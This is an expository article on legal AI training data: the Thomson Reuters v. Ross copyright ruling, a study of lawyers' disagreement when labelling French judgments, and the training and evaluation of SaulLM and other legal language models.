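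The merger doctrine raises a more difficult objection. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, protecting the expression would in effect protect the idea too, so the two "merge" and neither is protected. For example, an accurate one-sentence statement that a motor scooter counts as a vehicle under the park by-law has to mention a scooter, a vehicle and the by-law, which leaves little to vary except the order and a few verbs. The editors' own guidelines narrow the choice further. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges Review of Key AI Copyright Questions in Westlaw Case* (2025), Ross argued that "industry conventions and functionality dictate" the editors' decisions.

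Bibas rejected the merger defence briefly, reasoning that there are many ways to express a point of law from an opinion. On appeal, a group of newer research companies argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) that a single headnote lacks originality and that merger bars any copyright in it. After the appeal ruling, Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had got merger wrong and done a disservice to fair use.

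The disagreement is about what counts as the idea. The objection is strong if the idea is a single legal proposition, which can be stated in only a few ways, but weak if it is "the important points in this opinion", since two editors could easily produce different sets of headnotes. The selection of the 2,243 headnotes helps Thomson Reuters here, because each differs from the court's wording and so there were at least two ways to make the point. Two is not many, though, and outsiders can't judge how much choice the editors had because the list of headnotes is sealed too.

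Copyright in an annotation also depends on who wrote it. In its brief on appeal, Thomson Reuters (2025) argued that the Supreme Court had already held headnotes to be copyrightable in *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), a case about volumes compiled by a court reporter. Ross and its supporters relied on *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), in which the Supreme Court denied Georgia copyright in the annotations to its official code because an arm of the legislature had authored them. The cases are compatible because a private publisher can own notes that its employees write, even though officials who make the law cannot own their notes on it.

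### Why fair use failed

The fair-use defence depends on four factors. The two courts agreed on the result but not on every factor:

| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the copied work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount used | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

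Ross argued that its purpose in using the headnotes was transformative. Westlaw shows them to lawyers, but Ross only turned them into numerical data for training, and its users never saw them. The Third Circuit accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference but looked at the end product. Because both companies used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, the court considered Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

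Ross also relied on cases in which courts had allowed copying at an intermediate stage. In one, Google scanned whole libraries, but its search tool did not replace reading the books and could lead people to buy them. In others, game companies copied a console maker's code because they had no other way to find out how to make their games compatible. The court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from its ten million free opinions, but it used headnotes because that was quicker.

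The second factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are published and largely factual. Bibas had observed that writing them takes less creativity than writing a novel.

The courts split on the third factor. Bibas considered how much of the copied work reached the public, and no headnote did. The Third Circuit asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had, because the judicial opinions were available. Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes. That is about 22,000, close to the number Thomson Reuters accused it of copying; the 2,243 in the ruling are about 0.008%. Ross's argument did not persuade the court, partly because it regarded each headnote as a complete work. A developer whose copying stays inside the training process wins this factor under Bibas's approach but may not under the Third Circuit's.

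On market harm, the Third Circuit found that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace it, and some law firms switched. Bibas had also counted harm to a potential market in data for training legal AI. This argument is weaker because it is partly circular. Developers need training licences only if training without one is unlawful, which is the question the court has to decide.

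Bibas acknowledged a public interest in access to the law but found that freely available judicial opinions satisfied it. The public, he wrote, "has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law". IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company’s Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025) reported that Authors Alliance filed a brief supporting Ross's appeal, warning that the trial court's reasoning could inhibit researchers who copy material to extract facts.

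### How far the ruling reaches

Ross's system returned passages that judges had already written and generated no text of its own, so the ruling doesn't decide whether a developer may train a chatbot on copyrighted text. Thomson Reuters told the appeals court that "This is not a generative AI case" and that such copying might be fair use in other circumstances, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

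Commentators still disagree about the decision's influence. Madigan (2026) reads it as a threat to generative AI companies too, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners. Brinsa thinks it is a mistake to treat the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT, though other courts could adopt its method. The method seems most dangerous for specialised legal products. Unlike a general chatbot, which has many other purposes, a research assistant sold to law firms has much the same purpose as Westlaw, whether it quotes passages or writes its own answers.

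The appeal was also interlocutory, meaning it came before the case had finished. The Third Circuit answered only two questions Bibas had referred, on originality and fair use, and it did not review the Key Number System because Ross's briefs never challenged that part. A jury may still have to decide whether Ross copied the remaining headnotes and whether the copyright in some of the 2,243 has expired. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Other courts may follow it but do not have to.

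Ross has asked all the Third Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. By early December 2026, the court had published no ruling on the request, and there was no sign of a petition to the Supreme Court.

For now, anyone may train on judicial opinions, but someone may own the expert annotations that make them useful as training examples. An opinion passes the first of the KL3M project's three tests, while a modern Westlaw headnote fails all three. Some annotations are free to use, including headnotes old enough to be out of copyright and the syllabus that a federal employee writes for each US Supreme Court opinion, but the syllabuses cover only that court.

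Otherwise a developer has to get a licence or pay lawyers to read the opinions and write new questions, as Bibas said Ross could have done. A language model could now draft many of those questions, though a lawyer would still need to check which passages answer them. Thomson Reuters can train its own language model on its headnotes without a licence, and had already used them to train an AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

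## When expert annotators disagree: a study of French court decisions

Two lawyers may label the same passage of a judicial opinion differently, and the developer then has to decide which label the model should learn. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, measured how often experts disagreed on one narrow question about French judgments, and whether language models made errors on the same passages.

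The task is to decide whether a court has applied an article of the French Civil Code without naming it. Article 2274, for example, presumes good faith and requires anyone who alleges bad faith to prove it. A keyword search for "article 2274" would miss a judgment that applies this rule without citing it, such as one holding that a growing rent debt is not enough to prove a tenant's bad faith. Lawyers want to find such passages, and so do scholars who study how courts' use of a rule changes over time. The task also tests the ability to recognise the authority behind a decision, which is a basic part of legal reasoning.

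### How a strict filter chose the pairs

The team collected 182,155 decisions of first-instance civil courts from December 2023 to July 2025 and cut the judges' reasoning into short passages, typically about 50 words. They trained a search model on passages that cite an article, masking the citations so that the model had to match passages to articles by content. Then they ran it on decisions it had not seen. They dropped passages containing words such as "article", "loi" (statute) or "code", retrieved the five closest articles for each remaining passage, and discarded any article that the decision cited elsewhere. This left 40,566 passage-article pairs.

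OpenAI's model o3 then judged whether each passage implicitly applied its article, under instructions to answer no if there was any doubt. It answered yes for 4,206 pairs, about one in ten. One of the legally trained authors picked 1,015 of these, covering 418 articles, for lawyers to label.

The filter made the benchmark hard by design. The lawyers eventually rejected 565 of the 1,015 pairs. Each of these negative examples is a mistake by o3, so a model that reasons like o3 will tend to repeat it. The benchmark has no easy negatives, where a passage plainly has nothing to do with the article, so scores are probably lower than the same models or lawyers would get on ordinary passages.

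A strict filter might also have thrown out genuine examples. To check, the team gave 100 pairs that o3 had rejected to the annotators, who confirmed none as genuine. This puts the rate of missed examples below roughly 3%. But o3 rejected 36,360 pairs, so it could still have missed up to about 1,090 genuine examples.

### Computing kappa

Three of the authors, all trained in French civil law, did the annotation. Two of them, A1 and A2, labelled all 1,015 pairs independently and could open the full decision if they needed context.

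| | A2: yes | A2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| A1: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

They agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%. Two people who answered at random would also agree on some pairs, so kappa measures how far the annotators improved on chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

- The observed agreement, $p_o$, is 676/1,015 = 0.666.
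- A1 answered yes to 508/1,015 = 0.500 of the pairs and A2 to 681/1,015 = 0.671. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.500 × 0.671 = 0.336 of the pairs.
- By the same reasoning, both would say no to 0.500 × 0.329 = 0.164 of them.
- The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is the sum of the two, 0.500.

Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.500)/(1 − 0.500), or 0.33. The annotators achieved a third of the possible improvement on chance.

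A2 accepted 173 more pairs than A1, and the two disagreed on 339. If A2 had only been more lenient, accepting every pair that A1 accepted and 173 others, they would have disagreed on just those 173. The difference in strictness therefore accounts for about half of the disagreements. In the rest, A1 and A2 had different views about which passages qualified.

Kappa also depends on the sample. On the 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, A1 answered no every time and A2 answered no 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the pairs, but kappa is zero because that is the agreement expected by chance. Kappas from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

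### Where fact ends and law begins

The third annotator, A3, settled the 339 disputes and almost always ruled that the court had not applied the article:

| A3's ruling | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No: the passage only states facts or a party's claims | 147 | 43.4% |
| No: a special set of rules governs the case | 61 | 18.0% |
| No: other reasons | 106 | 31.3% |
| Yes | 25 | 7.4% |

In one dispute, a woman denies having given up her right to argue that a claim came too late. The passage adds that anyone who gives up this right tacitly must do so unequivocally, which is the test in article 2251. A1 recognised the test and answered yes. A2 and A3 answered no because the judge was only reporting her argument.

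A harder passage concerns Article 1219, which lets one party to a contract withhold performance if the other's failure to perform is serious enough. A court found no proof that a company had been without electricity permanently, and concluded that it was not justified in withholding performance entirely. A1 answered no, and the sentence does look like a finding about electricity, but A2 and A3 thought the judge was applying the requirement of seriousness. Floro and colleagues suggest that such sentences are difficult because a court simply states that the rule applies in a clear case but has to examine the facts first in a borderline one, so the sentence that decides the point reads like a finding of fact.

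The disputes over special rules are about which law binds the judge. In a consumer credit case, a judge used a phrase about written proof that appears in article 1361 of the Civil Code. A2 answered yes, but A1 and A3 answered no because consumer credit comes under the Consumer Code, which has its own rules of proof.

Floro and colleagues report that A3 sided with A1 in 73.5% of the disputes, which they take as a sign that A1 read more restrictively. The figure is weak evidence about A1's judgement on individual pairs, since somebody who rejected every disputed pair would have sided with A1 in 75.5% of them. Counting a pair as genuine only if both A1 and A2 had accepted it would give the same label as the final one in 990 of the 1,015 pairs. A more lenient third annotator could have produced a very different set of final labels.

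### Where the models went wrong

The team trained small classifiers on top of existing language models and tested each on pairs left out of its training. The best system, an ensemble of four models, found 62% of the genuine pairs, and 81% of the pairs it accepted were genuine. This gives an F1 score of 0.70, a modest improvement over the 0.63 scored by a classifier based on word frequencies and the 0.61 that answering yes to every pair would score.

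The ensemble wrongly accepted 66 pairs, and A1 and A2 had disagreed on 45 of them, about two-thirds. Disputed pairs make up only a third of the benchmark but 56% of the pairs whose final label is no, which are the only ones that can produce false positives. The ensemble wrongly accepted 14.3% of the disputed negatives, compared with 8.4% of the agreed ones. All nine individual classifiers also had a higher error rate on the disputed negatives, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of them. The difference remained after the team controlled for the length of the texts and the words they shared.

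The evidence shows only that when the ensemble wrongly accepted a pair, one of the two lawyers had often accepted it too. The paper's title claims more than this. The ensemble also missed 172 genuine pairs, and A1 and A2 had agreed on 161 of them. Counting both kinds of error, it was wrong on 27% of the agreed pairs and 17% of the disputed ones. The error rate was lower on disputed pairs mainly because their final label was nearly always no, so a program that always answered no would have been right on 93% of them.

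The ensemble's confidence was also misleading on disputed pairs. Of the pairs it scored as 80–90% likely to be genuine, 98% were genuine when the annotators had agreed, but only 38% when they had disagreed. Some of its errors may have come from missing context, because the models were given only the passage and the article.

The team also asked ten open models the question directly, without training them on it, and most answered yes far too often. Four of the more selective models were still useful for ranking. The team scored each pair mainly by how many of these four answered yes, and also by how closely the passage matched the article. Of the top 200 pairs, 151 (76%) were genuine, compared with about 89 expected in a random selection of the same size.

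A lawyer could work through a list like that, but all its pairs had already passed o3's filter. The decisions set aside for finding candidates contain 553,082 passages, so a search without the filter would start from a much weaker pool. The models tested are far behind today's best, which may well score higher, but better models would not remove the disagreement between the lawyers who wrote the answer key.

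### Agreement in other legal studies

Other teams have asked lawyers or law students to label styles of reasoning. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) used Karl Llewellyn's distinction between "formal" opinions, which present the result as following mechanically from rules, and "grand" ones, which look for rules that make sense given their social and economic effects. Four law students labeled 2,748 paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither.

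Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, tested the common claim that Czech courts are formalistic. In their example, a party misses a 15-day appeal deadline by one day because its lawyer was in hospital, and a formalistic judge dismisses the appeal. Annotators labelled 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts as formalistic or not, and marked which of eight types of argument appeared in each paragraph. The work took more than 1,000 hours.

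Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, studied simplified legal text, where replacing a word with a synonym can change the legal meaning. In Quebec law, for example, an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, but a "vehicle" may also move by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. GPT-4 simplified 297 passages from insurance forms, and five law students scored from 1 to 10 how well the simplifications preserved the legal meaning.

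Several of these studies report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two annotators. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement | How the team got a single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floro and colleagues | Whether a passage applies an article | Kappa 0.33 | Third annotator |
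| Thalken and colleagues | Formal, grand or neither | Alpha 0.63 | Group vote on paragraphs marked as uncertain |
| Koref and colleagues | Whether a whole decision is formalistic | Kappa 0.65 | Discussion, then an arbiter |
| Koref and colleagues | Type of argument in a paragraph | Alpha from 0.20 to 0.95 | Arbiter |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | Legal meaning preserved, from 1 to 10 | Alpha 0.10 | Average |

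Annotators tend to agree most when the text contains a visible clue to the right answer. The Czech annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a paragraph relied on case law (0.95), because courts normally cite the case. They agreed least on arguments from practical consequences (0.20). *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024) reports the same contrast. Law students initially agreed strongly on references to other laws (0.91) but much less on clauses that give somebody a legal power (0.25). The French team deliberately removed such clues, which helps explain their low kappa.

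A developer who builds training data from only the labels with high agreement will end up with many labels about citations and few about reasoning.

### What a developer can do about it

Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed published legal datasets and found that their developers had all removed every trace of disagreement between annotators, often with little explanation of how they reached the final labels. This is odd in law, where much of the courts' work is settling disputes that arise partly from different readings of the same text.

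**Majority vote** is cheap, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls it a strong baseline. However, it assumes that all annotators are equally skilled and that their errors are random. It also discards minority views, and *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that the resulting labels can be inconsistent with each other. In law they can even be contradictory. Suppose a fine for riding a scooter in the park is valid only if a scooter is a vehicle and the city had published the by-law properly:

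| | Is it a vehicle? | Was the by-law published? | Is the fine valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained on the majority labels would learn an argument that none of the annotators made. Averaging can similarly produce a score that nobody gave. If three students give a simplified clause 10 and two give it 1, the average is 6.4.

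Adjudication, in which one senior person decides the disputed cases, avoids such contradictions but can replace several opinions with one. Van Dijck and colleagues' arbiter, one of the researchers, was supposed to correct departures from the guidelines but leave genuine disagreements alone. After his review, agreement on which clauses were prohibitions rose from 0.71 to 0.98. The team found the scores suspiciously high and concluded that he had probably imposed his own interpretation. In *Annotators-in-the-loop*, Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023) regard some variation as natural, so they did not use a senior adjudicator when nine Italian legal professionals labelled the parts of court judgments.

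**Keeping every label** preserves the most information, and Koref and colleagues published all their labels alongside the arbiter's decisions. Developers can train on the individual labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), for example, groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group's perspective. This might suit the JUDGEBERT data, in which two of the five students were consistently stricter than the other three. However, having several lawyers read everything is expensive, and a careless slip looks the same as a considered opinion. A court also has to reach one result, and the fact that 60% of lawyers would answer yes is not a legal reason to answer yes.

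**A tighter codebook** gives annotators more detailed instructions to prevent disputes. Agreement among Thalken and colleagues' annotators rose after the team gave them a chart that broke each labeling decision into simple questions. Zanoli and colleagues let their annotators negotiate the guidelines over three meetings. But annotators may agree because they follow the same shortcut. For example, a rule that passages reporting a party's argument never count would have settled the dispute over article 2251, but it would give the wrong answer when a judge adopts that argument as the court's own.

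I think the best compromise is to store each annotator's label with a short reason, and to store the final label separately. Developers can still train on that single label, and anyone who later doubts it can see why the annotators disagreed.

### Is the disagreement open texture?

Floro and colleagues compare their disputed pairs to Hart's penumbra of borderline cases. They call this an analogy and say their data are consistent with it but do not prove it. If they are right, some of the disagreement comes from the law itself, and more training or better instructions will not remove it.

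However, Hart was writing about the words of legal rules, such as "vehicle". A1 and A2 had to decide whether the judge had applied article 1219, not whether a power cut was "sufficiently serious" under it. The unclear word in their task was "applied", which comes from the researchers' instructions and not from the Civil Code. Open texture could still contribute indirectly to their disagreement, because a vague standard makes a judge write at length about facts, and those passages are hard to classify.

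Vague guidelines explain some of the disputes at least as well. The published instructions include the question "Is the article implicitly applied?" and a list of possible answers, but no definition of "applied". Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, found a similar problem when two experts in human rights law highlighted the words that mattered to the outcome in 40 cases. The experts' agreement had an average kappa of 0.24. The team traced the disagreement mainly to missing legal context, such as which allegation was the main one and which part of a long treaty article was at issue. Giving annotators that context could fix this kind of disagreement.

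But clearer instructions don't always help. Koref and colleagues tried better definitions, extra examples, flowcharts and repeated revision, but agreement on the three most disputed types of argument improved only modestly. They concluded that most of the disagreements were reasonable and came from the concepts themselves. This is the best evidence that some disagreement can't be eliminated, although the concepts, such as "systemic interpretation", are scholars' categories rather than statutory terms.

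Annotators' habits also matter, as A2's leniency and the two strict students in the JUDGEBERT study show. A fixed habit should make an annotator's labels consistent over time, but van Dijck and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed with their own earlier labels. When the annotators labelled 20 provisions a second time, one student's kappa with their own earlier labels for "if-then" statements was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, although the same student's kappas with two colleagues had been 0.71 and 0.79. Van Dijck and colleagues infer that the annotators saw more than one answer as justified. Twenty provisions are too few for a precise estimate, but the result makes it hard to attribute all disagreement to habit.

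Repeated labelling could separate these explanations. *Consistency is Key* (2023) uses it to distinguish variation within one annotator from differences between annotators. A1 and A2 could relabel the 339 disputed pairs after a few months, using a written definition of "applied". Disputes that disappeared would probably have come from the instructions, while random changes in a lawyer's answers would indicate noise. If both lawyers kept their answers and each gave a legal reason the other accepted as respectable, the dispute would be a good candidate for open texture. Floro and colleagues did not run such a test, so a developer who trains a model on their disputed pairs can't know whether it will learn a feature of French law or one lawyer's strictness.

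## SaulLM, and whether extra legal training still helps

SaulLM is the best-documented open attempt to use legal data at every stage of training. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024) describes models of 54 and 141 billion parameters, built by a team mostly from the legal technology company Equall and released under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The team started from Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only two of eight subnetworks per layer, so the larger SaulLM model uses about 44 billion parameters at a time.

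In 2024 the larger SaulLM beat GPT-4 on a legal benchmark. That score is now dated, but the paper is still useful because it describes what went into each training stage and tests some of the stages separately.

### The recipe

Continued pretraining began with about 520 billion tokens of English text. Legal web pages made up 400 billion of them, or 77%. Another 50 billion came from the English part of MultiLegalPile, 15 billion from an open archive of US court opinions, 11 billion from US government collections of statutes, opinions and codes, and 0.19 billion from UK legislation. Colombo and colleagues don't explain how they chose the web pages, so it is hard to tell how much of the largest source is law rather than writing about law.

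The 520 billion is the total before cleaning, and the paper doesn't give the total after it. The team treated documents as near-duplicates if their similarity was 0.5 or higher. At that threshold, an amended statute would usually count as a copy of the old one.

About 2% of the training mix was general text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and GitHub, and 5% was mathematics, which the team found useful for preserving the model's reasoning. They also added general instructions with answers. Near the end of training, they gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and switched to higher-quality material, including a set of legal instructions.

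SaulLM's instruction tuning combined about a million general examples with synthetic legal dialogues written by Mixtral. Each dialogue opened with the same three turns. With the by-law on vehicles in the park, the user would ask about it, the assistant would restate the question with details such as the document's type and date, and the user would ask for the reasoning. If Mixtral misread the by-law, SaulLM was trained on the error as a good answer.

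The last stage was DPO on two general preference datasets (UltraFeedback and Orca) and legal pairs that the team made. The legal scenarios were synthetic, and a Mixtral model picked the better response for its factual accuracy, relevance and logical coherence. No lawyer chose between the legal answers in the procedure the paper describes, although the abstract calls this stage alignment with "human preferences in legal interpretations".

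This limits what a model can learn from the legal pairs. Suppose one answer relies on the repealed by-law and the other on its replacement. Mixtral can reliably pick the second only if it has information about the repeal, and the paper doesn't mention giving it a source text or answer key to check against. The three criteria also didn't include authority, so an answer could meet all of them while relying on a ruling that doesn't bind the court.

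### What each stage added

The team tested the models on LegalBench-Instruct, a version of the LegalBench benchmark with simpler prompts and a fixed answer format. LegalBench has 162 tasks, most of which ask for a label or a short extract. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each possible answer, so a model that answers yes to every yes-or-no question gets 50%. SaulLM-141B scored 75.3% and SaulLM-54B 73.3%, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4 and 70.2% for Meta's Llama 3.

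For the smaller model, Colombo and colleagues also ran the later stages on Mixtral without the legal pretraining:

| | After instruction tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|
| Without continued pretraining | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| With continued pretraining | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Continued pretraining added 7 points after instruction tuning and 8 after DPO, which the paper summarises as about 7%. Without the extra pretraining, the team's instruction-tuned model scored below Mistral's own instruction-tuned Mixtral (0.64), and DPO brought it only one point ahead.

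This is good evidence that the pretraining stage helped, but the legal documents may not account for all of the gain. The training mix also included mathematics, general instructions, and part of LawInstruct, a collection of legal tasks rewritten as instructions. Some LawInstruct tasks overlap with LegalBench. Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LawInstruct*, left the overlapping tasks out of their main tests, but Colombo and colleagues don't mention doing this. They do say that Mixtral had probably already seen most of their public data. If so, some of the gain came from more training on familiar text.

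DPO added 6 or 7 points on average, but its effect differed between kinds of task:

| Category | What the model does | Tasks that improved | Tasks that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Spots a legal issue in a description | 100% | 0% |
| Interpretation | Works out what a clause or document provides | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| Rules | Recalls a legal rule | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Rhetoric | Identifies the role of a passage or argument | 44.4% | 55.6% |
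| Conclusion | Applies a rule to facts | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. It lists conclusion and rhetoric among the categories that improved, and mentions a drop only in some interpretation tasks. The interpretation row must be labeled correctly, because 65.1% can't be a share of fewer than 43 tasks and no other category has that many. Swapping the two columns would fit the text on conclusion, rhetoric and interpretation but contradict it on rules and issues, and would be hard to reconcile with the 7-point rise in the average. The table as printed is probably correct, but it counts tasks and ignores the size of each change, so a few large gains could still have raised a category's average.

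If that reading is right, DPO made the model worse at most of the LegalBench tasks that require it to apply a rule to facts. Those tasks are the part of the benchmark closest to the case of the man in the wheelchair.

Colombo and colleagues attribute many of the drops in interpretation scores to DPO making the model's answers longer, which kept the scoring program from finding the answer in the text. This is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence for the gains, since the change in format may have raised other scores without any change in legal ability. The team also reports no DPO run on the general pairs alone, so it is unclear whether the legal pairs contributed anything.

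Size helped more consistently. The 141B model beat the 54B model on most tasks in every category, although the smaller model did better on roughly a fifth of the conclusion, interpretation and rule tasks.

### Catastrophic forgetting

SaulLM's training mix included general text to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities while it learns something new. The same parameters serve many abilities, and training on legal text adjusts them only to predict legal text better, so the loss doesn't rise if the model gets worse at writing code.

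A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how training on legal text can make a model worse at general text. Suppose the error on general text is $(a-1)^2$ and the error on legal text is $(a+b-3)^2$. The model starts at $a=1$, $b=0$, which is perfect for general text. Training on legal text alone raises both parameters equally, because both affect the legal error equally, and stops at $a=2$, $b=1$. The legal error is now zero, but the general error has risen from 0 to 1. If even 2% of the training uses general text, a practice developers call replay, the general error keeps pulling $a$ back towards 1, and training eventually settles at $a=1$, $b=2$, where both errors are zero. A large network has billions of parameters and often many solutions that suit both kinds of text, so a little replay can help a lot.

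Instruction-following is especially vulnerable to forgetting, because judgments and statutes rarely contain a request followed by a helpful reply. Colombo and colleagues found SaulLM slightly weaker than Mixtral and Llama 3 at following general instructions, but forgetting is probably not the main reason. The team appears to have started from the base version of Mixtral, which had no instruction tuning, so they had to teach the model this skill themselves. They acknowledge that the tuning behind Mixtral and Llama 3 is hard to reproduce, partly because such tuning often uses private data. Their instruction-tuned Mixtral scored 0.59 and Mistral's scored 0.64, which gives a rough idea of how much weaker their tuning was.

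Starting from a finished chat model avoids that problem but puts more existing skills at risk. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, did this when they built Thomson Reuters's language model from the open model Qwen3.5. They report that forgetting in large models now tends to be a gradual loss of particular skills, which is harder to notice than a sudden collapse. Their final model scored 39.9 on coding tests, down from 43.9 for Qwen3.5.

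They first tried gentler continued pretraining, with smaller updates, fewer tokens, or a method that restricts how the weights can change. Each reduced forgetting, but also reduced what the model learned about its target fields by a similar amount. After the later training stages, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped continued pretraining.

Heavy training followed by merging worked better. Merging averages each parameter's value before and after the extra training:

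$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

If a parameter was 0.20 before and 0.60 after, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the merged value is 0.32. The team tried between 20 and 200 billion tokens and several learning rates and values of $\alpha$. The best results came from strong training followed by a merge that kept relatively little of the change. After the same later stages, a model made this way scored higher on both professional and general tests than the one without continued pretraining. This is the most useful recent evidence that continued pretraining can still improve a large model. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the team reports the comparison in standardised scores.

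### Legal training that helped some models and not others

LawInstruct gave an early sign that SaulLM's gains might not carry over to other models. Niklaus and colleagues turned 58 existing legal datasets into about 12 million instructions with answers, covering 24 languages and 17 jurisdictions. In one example, the question is how handing a bank teller a note that politely requests $1,000 differs from asking for charity, and the answer cites a Missouri case in which an appeals court reduced a robbery conviction to stealing.

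The team trained four sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model, on these instructions mixed with general ones. They also tested versions that first had continued pretraining on MultiLegalPile. The LegalBench scores were:

| Size | Original model | Instruction tuning | Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.3 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| Base | 29.9 | 44.9 | 44.6 |
| XL | 50.1 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
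| XXL | 31.3 | 59.6 | 59.1 |

Instruction tuning raised the score at every model size, but continued pretraining added to it only for the smallest model. Even that gain is doubtful, because it came entirely from the issue-spotting tasks, where the score rose from 25.0 to 51.6, while the average of the other four categories fell slightly. Issue-spotting tasks are yes-or-no questions, so 51.6 is about what random guessing would achieve. The original model had scored 0.3, far below chance, which suggests that it was not giving answers in the expected form, and the extra training probably taught it to answer yes or no.

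The XXL model's large gain is similarly uncertain. Niklaus and colleagues measured a score of 31.3 for the original model, but they also cite a published LegalBench score of 60.1 for it, slightly higher than its score after legal tuning. The two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks, but the true gain could be close to zero.

Much of the gain also came from general instructions. In a separate experiment on the XL model, they alone raised the score from 48.3 to 56.0, and adding legal instructions brought it to 59.1. Legal instructions alone lowered the score. Results also varied by task. After tuning, the XL model scored about 10 points lower on contract-review tasks from the CUAD dataset, perhaps because LawInstruct's instructions were worded differently.

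Niklaus and colleagues conclude that the benefits of legal training don't extend to all tasks, training methods and model sizes. They suggest that larger models may gain less from continued pretraining because they retain more from their original training. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because they changed the training objective and input length between the two stages, which may have weakened the versions with continued pretraining.

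Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, working with Peter Henderson of Pile of Law, tested a different kind of model. ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, classifies and retrieves text but doesn't write answers. Its developers trained it on two trillion tokens, about 500 times as much as BERT, so it might seem to have little left to learn from legal text. Stammbach continued its pretraining on 8.3 million US court opinions, or 13 billion words, and found gains of roughly 1 to 3 points, similar to those of the first legal BERT models:

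| Task | ModernBERT | With legal pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sort Supreme Court opinions by subject | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| Pick the correct statement of a ruling (CaseHOLD) | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Find the passage that a court cited | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Find the passage that bears on a bar exam question | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The figures for the two retrieval tasks measure how often the right passage was among the top ten results. The bar exam score doubled but remained very poor.

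Longer inputs helped more than legal training did. When Stammbach raised the input limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, the original model's score for sorting Supreme Court opinions rose by 8.5 points. Legal pretraining added 4.7 points with the short limit but only 2.2 with the long one. Perhaps prior exposure to legal language mattered less once the model could process more of each opinion.

Training a new model only on court opinions, with a specialised legal vocabulary, mostly gave worse results than continuing to train ModernBERT, except on some retrieval tasks. The legal vocabulary offered little advantage, since ModernBERT's ordinary one needed only 1.9% more tokens for the same opinions. Pretraining on American opinions also made the larger model worse at filling in terms from European human rights law.

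### Specialised models against current general ones

Older legal models score poorly in comparisons from 2026. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law, scoring the answers against lists of points written by legal experts. SaulLM-54B scored 9.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best general model, Kimi K2.6. This is not a fair test of SaulLM, because its legal training was in English and on other legal systems, and it is older than its rivals. But LawLLM-7B, an earlier model built for Chinese law, did little better, at 10.9%.

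*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern on a test of writing Chinese judgments. Two older legal models averaged 0.37 and 0.45, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 0.75. The paper attributes the legal models' lower scores to their outdated base models.

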